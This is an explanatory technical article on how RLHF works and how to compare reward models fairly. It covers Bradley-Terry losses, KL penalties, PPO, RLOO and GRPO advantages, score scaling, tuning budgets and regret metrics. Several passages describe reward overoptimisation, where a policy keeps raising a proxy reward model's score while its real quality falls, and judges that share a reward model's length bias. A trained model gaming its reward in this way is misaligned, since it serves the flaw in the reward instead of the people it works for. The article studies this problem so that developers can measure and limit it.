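# Comparing reward models by the policy improvement they produce in RLHF

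## What is a reward model, and why compare reward models by the policies they train?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that score higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term that formally means a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The policy learns from the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. A developer choosing between reward models can train a policy with each and measure how good the policies are. This is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on cheaper ones.

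Researchers first applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarising text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of general-purpose models based on GPT-3. Those models are now outdated, but their pipeline is still the easiest to learn from.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

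The pipeline starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next word of internet text but follows instructions poorly. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for this work and trained on about 13,000 prompts. The model saved at the end of a step is called a checkpoint, and later steps start from it.

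In the second step, people compare answers instead of writing them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so four answers produce six pairs and nine produce 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Language models now do much of this labelling. For *RewardBench 2*, for instance, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a public collection of about 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o had picked the better answer.

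The third step produces the reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on the preference pairs until the preferred answer tends to score higher than the rejected one.

What "tends to" means comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

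P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the chance that a labeller prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%.

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

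loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer).

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens the score gap where labellers agree and keeps it small where they disagree. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are so alike. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

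The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as 2 and 1, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and a raw score of 5 from one reward model can't be compared with a 5 from another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

### Reinforcement learning and its four models

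In the last step, the policy generates answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change to the policy small.

A reward model has learned from a finite set of answers, and its scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the SFT model. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

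E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy generates, r(x, y) its score, and π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to that answer. In words: earn a high average score, minus a charge for making answers much more probable than the reference policy makes them. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The whole charge is the KL penalty, and β sets its price.

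The penalty on each token (a word or piece of a word) is tiny, but it adds up over an answer. Suppose training has made each token in a 300-token answer 5% more probable. The logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and old probabilities is then about 14.6, so at the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.29 points. For their final models, they also added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF alone had lowered its results on some public benchmarks. Some researchers instead set a fixed limit on the KL divergence and maximise the expected score within it, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

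A PPO run involves four models, and each of them starts from some checkpoint.

| Model | Role in the run | Do its weights change? | Starting point in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the answers | Yes | An SFT model |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | The same SFT model |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned on public language tasks and then trained on the preference pairs |
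| Value model | Predicts, partway through an answer, the reward to come | Yes | The trained reward model |

Ouyang and colleagues chose the starting point in the third row "mostly for historical reasons" and found similar results when they began from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. They also used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. Replacing the reward model in such a run may also unintentionally change the value model's starting point.

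### Measuring a reward model

Policy improvement is the change in a policy's quality from its initial checkpoint to the end of training, measured by something other than the reward model that trained it. A rising score from that reward model is not evidence of quality, because the training algorithm directly optimizes the score. Malik and colleagues, for example, measured quality by average score on nine benchmark tasks. Their initial checkpoint scored 54.1. PPO with their most successful reward model raised this to 60.7, an improvement of 6.6 points, while PPO with a reward model trained on deliberately reversed preferences lowered it to 38.0.

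The judge can also be a group of people, or another reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the use of a reward model as judge because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then trained a policy on a small model's score, the proxy reward, and tracked the gold reward alongside it. Both rose at first, but later the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, which they call overoptimisation.

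Aouad and colleagues rebuilt this set-up with current models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The set-up makes measurement cheap and repeatable, but findings about the gap between proxy and gold apply to human judgement only as far as the gold model resembles it. The gold model is itself an imperfect learned model, so a policy could score highly on it with outputs that people would not like.

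Measuring preference accuracy requires no policy. It is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Some benchmarks use larger sets. In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing gets 25%, and 70% is harder to reach than it is on pairs. When the labels come from people, 100% is not a realistic target because people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of labellers they had been trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy, which is about as well as one labeller predicts another.

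Best-of-N is an intermediate test between a benchmark and a training run. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is the output; no weights change. If an outside judge finds that the chosen answers improve as N grows, the reward model is picking well. But best-of-N can only select from what the policy already produces, so it stays close to the original policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most about log N − (N − 1)/N, which Gao and colleagues use as the exact figure. That comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and only about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original policy because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

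### Why cheaper tests took over

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that because a reward model exists to guide training, in principle only the quality of the language model after RLHF matters. They call the full RLHF procedure "prohibitively expensive" and propose a set of cheaper measurements as a substitute.

Malik and colleagues report that benchmarking a reward model of 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes, while a single PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. They benchmarked more than 160 models in around 30 GPU-hours, so one PPO run used about 25 times as much GPU time as benchmarking the entire collection. After a run, someone still has to evaluate the policy. Frick and colleagues put their policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous answers, and had to wait for the votes.

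Because of these costs, developers usually pick a reward model by its benchmark accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the order of scores within a fixed set of answers, most of them from other models. Training also depends on the size of the score differences, and the answers come from the policy itself, whose output changes during training. Malik and colleagues, who built one of these benchmarks, conclude that a good accuracy score is a prerequisite for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it.

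### A learned reward in a 2026 recipe

Much recent reinforcement learning on language models uses verifiable rewards instead of learned rewards, which are a trained model's estimates of what people would prefer. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Learned rewards are still used for tasks that have no such check, such as writing a short story or giving advice.

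Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fully document one example in *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's open recipe for turning GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, into an assistant. The recipe has eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RLHF. The stages in between train reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because they consider a learned reward especially easy to exploit, and this order shortens the time the policy spends training on that reward.

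Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as their reward model, choosing an open model over an in-house one to keep the recipe reproducible. It scored the policy's own answers to 75,815 prompts kept from HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset whose answers and labels they did not use for training. A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers. They trained the policy with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value model and instead compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, rose from 83.06 to 89.05 on hard prompts and from 38.56 to 52.97 on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points.

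That is a large policy improvement by an outside measure, although the vendor's own assistant from the same base model still scores higher on creative writing, at 60.3. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the reward model. When Chang and colleagues used prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They attribute this to the reward model, which could not reliably score answers to those prompts. The 14-point gain on creative writing therefore came from the combination of reward model, prompt set, length penalty and initial checkpoint. Isolating the reward model's contribution would take a second run that changes only the reward model.

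## How does PPO turn reward scores into a changed policy?

Even when two runs differ only in the reward model, the training algorithm affects what the comparison measures. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an answer is than the policy's usual answers. It then changes the policy's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Which properties of the scores are preserved in the conversion depends on the algorithm.

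*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO is still the most common algorithm for training with a learned reward model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). It runs for hundreds of iterations. In each one, the reward model scores a batch of the policy's answers, PPO estimates an advantage for every token, and an optimiser updates the policy and the value model.

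### From one score to a reward for every token

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a typical open implementation of PPO. Each batch had 64 prompts with one answer each, and training needed about 900 updates to converge. Generating the answers took more than 95% of the training time.

The reward model gives one score to a finished answer, but PPO treats the answer as a series of decisions, one per token, and each decision needs its own reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually add the whole score at the end of the answer and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. The reward for token t is

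r_t = −β · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token,

where y_t is the token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Suppose an answer has three tokens and a score of 3, β is 0.05, and the three logarithms are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The rewards are then −0.01, 0.005 and 2.975. The second token earns a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does. The three rewards add up to 2.97, which is the score minus the penalty for the whole answer. In the first iteration the policy and the reference policy are usually identical, so the penalties are all zero.

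Implementations sometimes override the reward model's score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gave a fixed reward of −10 to any answer that hit the length limit before finishing.

### Estimating advantages with the value model

A score of 3 is better than expected on a prompt where the policy usually gets 2, and worse than expected where it usually gets 5. PPO therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward, which comes from a value model. At each point in an answer, the value model predicts the reward still to come if the current policy writes the rest. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after the policy has chosen that token, minus the expected reward before the choice. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

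Write s_t for the prompt plus the tokens before token t, and V(s_t) for the value model's prediction at that point. The change in outlook when token t arrives is

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but RLHF implementations typically set it to 1. No reward remains after the last token, so V is zero there.

In the same three-token answer, suppose the value model predicts 2.0 before the first token, 2.5 after it and 2.2 after the second, and the final score is 3. Ignoring the small KL terms, the values of δ are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. By this measure the second token was a mistake, but that judgement depends entirely on two predictions from the value model, which could be wrong. Subtracting each prediction from the final score instead gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8. This relies less on the value model, but each token also gets credit or blame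 for luck in the sampling of later tokens.

Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, blends the two approaches:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The hat marks an estimate, and the sum runs to the end of the answer. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the current token's estimate weights later changes in expected reward.

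| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training makes the second token less probable at λ = 0 but more probable at λ = 0.95, the setting used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. A low λ gives steadier estimates, but the value model's errors bias the policy's update. Setting λ = 1 removes that bias but makes the estimates noisier. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that noise was the smaller problem in RLHF. In their PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, each lower setting of λ gave a lower reward. Their explanation is that a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates are less erratic than those of a robot controller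 that starts from random weights.

The value model is trained during the same run. Its loss for each token is ½(V(s_t) − G_t)², where G_t is the sum of the rewards from token t to the end of the answer. Many implementations initialize it as a copy of the reward model, but standard reward models can score unfinished answers poorly. Nikulkov tested seven of them on pairs of answers. They scored the better answer higher 84% to 94% of the time when given both answers in full, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, because their training had used only the output at the last token. Nikulkov reports that a value model initialized from a reward model needs 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and that the policy can learn from misleading advantages in the meantime.

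The damage may be small. Nikulkov also trained reward models to predict their own final score throughout an answer, and built a value model from one of these by adding a small trainable adapter. Another language model preferred the resulting policy's answers in 33.7% of comparisons and those of a standard PPO policy in 34.3%. The remaining comparisons were tied or depended on the order of the answers. This shows no detectable difference in final quality, although the result comes from a single set-up.

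### The clipped update

With the advantages in hand, the optimiser could simply raise or lower each token's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. Because answers are so expensive to generate, PPO was built to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, though, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO keeps track of the difference with the probability ratio

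ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t),

where θ stands for the weights that the optimiser is changing and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio is 1 before the first update. The optimiser then changes θ to increase the clipped objective,

L(θ) = average over tokens of min( ρ_t(θ)·Â_t , clip(ρ_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â_t ).

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

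Suppose an update has raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3, and clipping caps the ratio at 1.2. If the token's advantage is 0.94, the unclipped term is 1.22 and the clipped term is 1.13. The objective uses the minimum, 1.13, which stays the same if the probability rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is −0.5, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so lowering the probability still improves the objective. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move a probability further in the direction its advantage favours once the ratio passes the limit, but keeps the incentive to reverse a change in the wrong direction.

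*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping does not cap the ratio itself. All tokens share the same weights, so updates driven by other tokens can still push a token's ratio past 1.2. Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference policy over the whole run. Small steps in each iteration can still add up to a large change from the starting policy.

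Schulman and colleagues found clipping essential on seven simulated robot tasks. With results scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. Clipping seems to matter much less for language models. In the RLHF runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, it took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. The default settings in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* allow only one update per batch, so the ratio is still 1 when the optimiser computes that update, and clipping has no effect. In such a run, the advantages almost entirely determine how the policy changes.

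### RLOO and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt

A value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to learn token-by-token predictions from a score given only at the end of the answer. RLOO and GRPO don't use a value model. Instead, they sample several answers to the same prompt and use the group's scores to estimate the expected score.

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 that changes the log-probability of an action in proportion to the reward it earned. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models by treating the entire answer as one action, since the reward model never scores anything shorter. For k answers to a prompt, the advantage of answer i is

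A_i = R_i − (sum of the other answers' rewards) / (k − 1),

where R_i is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole answer. Leaving out the answer's own reward means that the baseline does not depend on the answer it judges, so subtracting it reduces noise in the update without biasing it.

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6 before any KL penalty. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the other three scores. For the answer that scored 6, that average is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, so its advantage is 4. For the answer that scored 1, the average is (2 + 3 + 6) / 3, or about 3.67, so its advantage is about −2.67. The answers that scored 2 and 3 have advantages of about −1.33 and 0.

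GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The example scores have a mean of 3, so their differences from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The squared differences add up to 14, so the standard deviation is √(14/4), or about 1.87. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage and then uses PPO's clipped objective.

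On this one prompt, RLOO and GRPO produce advantages in the same proportions, because RLOO multiplies the differences from the mean by 4/3 and GRPO divides them by 1.87. The methods differ when a batch contains many prompts. If the answers to a second prompt score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05, RLOO gives them advantages a hundred times smaller than those on the first prompt, so the second prompt barely affects the policy. GRPO gives them the same advantages as on the first prompt. This helps if the reward model has detected a real but slight difference, but if the four answers are equally good, GRPO gives noise as much weight as the larger differences on the first prompt. Some versions add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, but this only matters when the scores are almost identical.

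PPO and RLOO subtract the KL penalty from the reward before they compute advantages, whereas GRPO computes advantages from the scores alone and then subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard implementation. It also says GRPO often uses far more answers per prompt than other methods, because it calculates an answer's advantage only by comparison with the other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04.

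### What happens when the scores shift or stretch

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary. The zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt. The scale isn't arbitrary in the same way, but it still varies between reward models, depending on how confident each model's predictions became during training. The table shows how these differences affect the example.

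| Scores for four answers | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 11, 12, 13, 16 (10 added) | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 10, 20, 30, 60 (multiplied by 10) | −26.7, −13.3, 0, 40 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.1 (same order, different gaps) | −1.70, −0.37, 0.97, 1.10 | −1.50, −0.32, 0.85, 0.97 |

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the advantages in RLOO or GRPO, because the average they subtract includes the same constant, but it can change them in PPO. If the three-token answer from earlier scored 13 instead of 3 while the value model's predictions stayed the same, its advantages at λ = 1 would be 11.0, 10.5 and 10.8. Every token would appear much better than expected until the value model's predictions rose to match the new scores. A value model that starts as a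 copy of the shifted reward model already includes the constant, but one that starts from another checkpoint has to learn it.

Many PPO implementations also whiten the advantages by subtracting their batch average and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes most of any shift in reward scores that is the same for all prompts. A shift that differs between prompts remains, and the value model has to learn it for each prompt. The single constant that Ouyang and colleagues used to centre the InstructGPT scores can't remove it either.

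The zero point also matters whenever a fixed number enters the reward. Giving unfinished answers a score of −10 is a severe penalty if ordinary answers score around 3, but it would reward the policy for never finishing if they score around −12. This also applies to RLOO and GRPO, because changing the reward model's zero point shifts the scores of finished answers but not the fixed penalty.

Multiplying the scores by ten makes RLOO's advantages, and so its raw gradient, ten times larger. This often changes the step size only modestly, because common optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. But it also weakens the KL penalty relative to the score, because maximising ten times the score minus β times the KL divergence is the same problem as maximising the original score with β divided by ten. A developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of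 scores therefore effectively lowers the penalty.

This balance is sensitive to the scale of the scores. In the policy that maximises the penalised objective, an answer's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(r/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, their scores differ by 0.1, and β is 0.05, this optimal policy makes the higher-scoring answer exp(2), or about 7, times as likely as the other. Doubling all the scores raises that ratio to about 55, even though the ranking of the answers stays the same.

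Standardising the rewards keeps the KL penalty's weight independent of the score scale only if it happens before the penalty is applied. Suppose the answer that scored 6 carries a KL penalty of 1 and the others carry none. Its RLOO advantage falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. With scores ten times larger, it falls only from 40 to 39. If an implementation subtracted the penalty first and then applied GRPO's formula, the advantage would be 1.52 at the original scale and 1.60 at the larger one. To two decimal places, 1.60 is also the advantage with no penalty. Standard GRPO avoids this by keeping the penalty outside the advantages, so β keeps the same weight when the scores change scale.

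Some evidence suggests that scale matters less in practice than this arithmetic implies. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used raw scores and describes PPO as "quite robust" to the very different output ranges of its reward models. Those runs whitened the advantages, which would control the size of the updates but not the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. The remark appears in a list of implementation choices without figures, so it is weak evidence about reward models whose scales differ several-fold. The same experiments needed a lower β, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, to get the most from reward models with 70 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimise, but a narrower range of scores would also call for a lower β.

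### Same ranking, different training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled the reward model so that its scores on answers sampled from the initial language model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rescaling two reward models this way, using the same prompts and answers, puts both on a common scale before the KL penalty is applied. Their zero points on individual prompts can still differ, which matters in PPO.

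In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues varied β during training, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target divergence and changed β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the policy was too far from the initial model and lowering it when the policy was too close. A reward model with inflated scores would push the policy further at first, and β would then rise to compensate.

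With either correction, two reward models that rank answers the same way can still train the policy differently. In the last row of the table, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 3.1 instead of the original 1, 2, 3 and 6. The order is unchanged, so both reward models have the same preference accuracy on these answers. Yet the third answer, which had an advantage of zero, now gets almost as much encouragement as the best one. GRPO's standardisation doesn't undo this, because no shift or change of scale turns one set of scores into the other. A policy trained on the original scores learns to favour one outstanding answer, while a policy trained on the new scores learns to favour two good ones about equally. The gaps between scores can also affect the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that barely separates the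 policy's likely answers trains it slowly, even if its ranking is perfect.

The relative gaps between scores are part of how a reward model evaluates answers, so they should affect the comparison. The units of the scores are arbitrary and depend on how each model was trained. If a developer uses raw scores from two reward models in PPO or RLOO with the same β, the difference in units gives the two policies different effective KL penalties. One reward model may then produce the better policy because its units happened to suit that β.

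## How is a fair comparison of reward models run and scored?

A fair comparison trains the same initial policy separately with each reward model and keeps everything else the same. Any difference between the final policies then comes from the reward models or from chance. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, define what such a comparison estimates:

μ(r) = E[ g(x, y) ], where y is an answer sampled from π_r.

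Here π_r is the policy that training on the reward r produces, and g is a measure of answer quality that doesn't depend on r. For a given initial policy, reward model A beats reward model B if μ(A) is greater than μ(B). The hard choices are what to hold constant, how much tuning to allow and what to use as g.

### Changing only the reward model

All runs need the same initial checkpoint and reference policy, the same training prompts in the same order, and the same optimiser settings. They also need the same generation budget, which covers the number of answers per prompt, their maximum length, the sampling temperature and the number of updates. The same judge should then score every policy, including the initial one, on the same test prompts.

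In PPO, swapping the reward model can also change the value model's starting point. Starting every value model from the same checkpoint avoids this, as does using an algorithm with no value model. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging uses far more computation than one that only outputs a number, so two runs with equal generation budgets for the policy can differ greatly in total computation.

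The rewards need a common scale before training starts. One option is the rescaling that Ziegler and colleagues used, which preserves the relative gaps between scores. Another is to keep only the order of the answers to each prompt and assign fixed rewards by rank. Ranks work even for reward models that produce no scores, but they discard the gaps, so a reward model gains no advantage from being good at telling a large improvement from a slight one.

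### How much tuning to allow

Using identical settings for every reward model sounds fair, but the settings may suit one of them better. Suppose a developer trains a policy with reward models A and B at three values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, and gets these invented benchmark scores:

| β | Policy trained with A | Policy trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| 0.05 | 61.0 | 60.4 |
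| 0.10 | 60.5 | 59.8 |

With β fixed at 0.05, A wins by 0.6 points, but with β fixed at 0.02, B wins by 1.5. If each reward model gets its own best β, B wins by 0.5. Putting the scores on a common scale makes the result depend less on the choice of β but doesn't remove the dependence, because a reward model that makes more mistakes may still need a larger β.

The argument against tuning each reward model separately is that the one with more tuning runs gets an advantage. Suppose the settings make no real difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of five runs will on average be about 0.7 points above the true mean, and the best of ten about 0.9 points above it. A team that tries ten settings for its own reward model and one for a rival's therefore gives its own an average advantage of about 0.9 points. Equal search budgets remove this bias between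 reward models, though both winning scores are still too high.

The right comparison depends on how the developer will use the winning reward model. A developer who wants to use a new reward model in an existing training recipe should compare reward models with that recipe's settings. A developer who will tune the recipe around the winner should tune it separately for each reward model, with the same number of runs and the same range of settings. The developer should fix the number of runs and the range in advance, choose the settings on validation prompts, and then rerun the chosen settings with new random seeds and score them on separate test prompts. Also reporting results with the same settings for each reward model shows whether the winner depends on tuning.

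A run saves many checkpoints, and choosing the one with the highest test score is another search over noisy results. The rule could instead be to take the last checkpoint after a fixed number of updates, or the one an outside judge rates highest on validation prompts. The reward model's own score is unsuitable for choosing a checkpoint because it may keep rising after overoptimisation has set in.

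### What to use as the measure of quality

Human votes are closest to what RLHF is meant to improve, but they are slow to collect and noisy. Even with independent votes and no ties, measuring a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 votes. Voters can also miss mistakes, such as an error in a calculation they didn't check.

A language-model judge can compare thousands of answers in hours and applies the same instructions to each, but it has its own systematic biases and may favour long or heavily formatted answers. A stronger gold reward model costs even less to run and lets researchers track quality throughout training, but it is also an imperfect learned model.

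Tasks with checkable answers avoid most of these problems. IFEval, for instance, gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format. Its scores aren't biased toward long answers, but they also don't measure the quality of a 200-word story. Checkable tasks are therefore most useful for catching damage that a judge of open-ended answers would overlook.

A judge's most serious errors are the ones it shares with the reward model. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overvalues, and a judge with the same bias scores that change as an improvement. Suppose training with reward model A raises true quality by 1.0 points and lengthens answers by 50 tokens, while training with reward model B raises quality by 0.7 points and lengthens answers by 300 tokens. A judge that adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 tokens would give A a gain of 1.1 and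 B a gain of 1.3, ranking B first even though A improved quality more. A bias that only the judge has does less harm on average, because training doesn't steer the policy towards it.

Using a judge from a different model family than the reward model helps avoid shared biases, although models from different companies can still share a preference for length. Some benchmarks correct for known biases statistically. AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to reference answers on 805 queries, has a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard has a version that adjusts for length and for Markdown features such as headings, lists and bold text. These corrections only address biases that someone has thought to measure, and they can remove credit for answers that are longer because they are more complete.

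### Regret

Policy improvement measures how far a policy has come from its starting point. Regret measures how far it remains from the best result it could have reached. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min),

where J(π) is the policy's average gold reward, and J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the initial policy. A regret of 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. If the attainable range runs from −0.8 to 3.2 and the policy scores 2.5, its regret is 0.7 / 4.0, or 0.175.

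Nobody can compute J_max for a language model, because that would mean searching all possible policies. Wen and colleagues instead train a second policy directly on the gold reward, with exactly the same hyperparameters, and calculate

(J(π) − J(π_0)) / (J(π_gold) − J(π_0)),

where π_0 is the initial policy and π_gold is the one trained on the gold reward. They call this the normalised drop ratio, but the formula gives the share of the available gain that the policy achieved, so higher is better. If the initial policy scores 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. A proxy-trained policy that fell to 0.6 would get −0.2. The ratio can also exceed 1, since the gold-trained policy is only the result of one training run and not a true optimum.

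The ratio stays the same if the zero point or units of the gold scores change, which makes it convenient for comparing results across gold models. It becomes unreliable when training on the gold reward barely helps. If that training raises the gold score by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the evaluated policy's score changes the ratio by 0.5.

The gold-trained run also helps explain why a policy failed to improve. Wen and colleagues point out that testing the final policy alone isn't enough to tell a bad reward model from bad policy optimisation. If the policy trained on the gold reward also fails to improve, the optimisation is more likely the problem.

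In their own experiment, they trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on data with a different share of the preference labels flipped, and then trained a policy on each reward model with PPO. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy from ten PPO runs. But all ten reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same answers, so they probably share many mistakes, and regret measured by people could be larger.

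### EnGRICH: four reward models and one policy

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, ran a comparison that follows most of this protocol. They studied generative reward models, which read two answers, write a critique of both and name the better one. They trained four of these from Gemma3-12B, a Google model, with different methods:

- Outcome-GRPO rewards the reward model, during its own training, only for naming the right answer.
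- RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF also reward it for critiques that agree with human ones.
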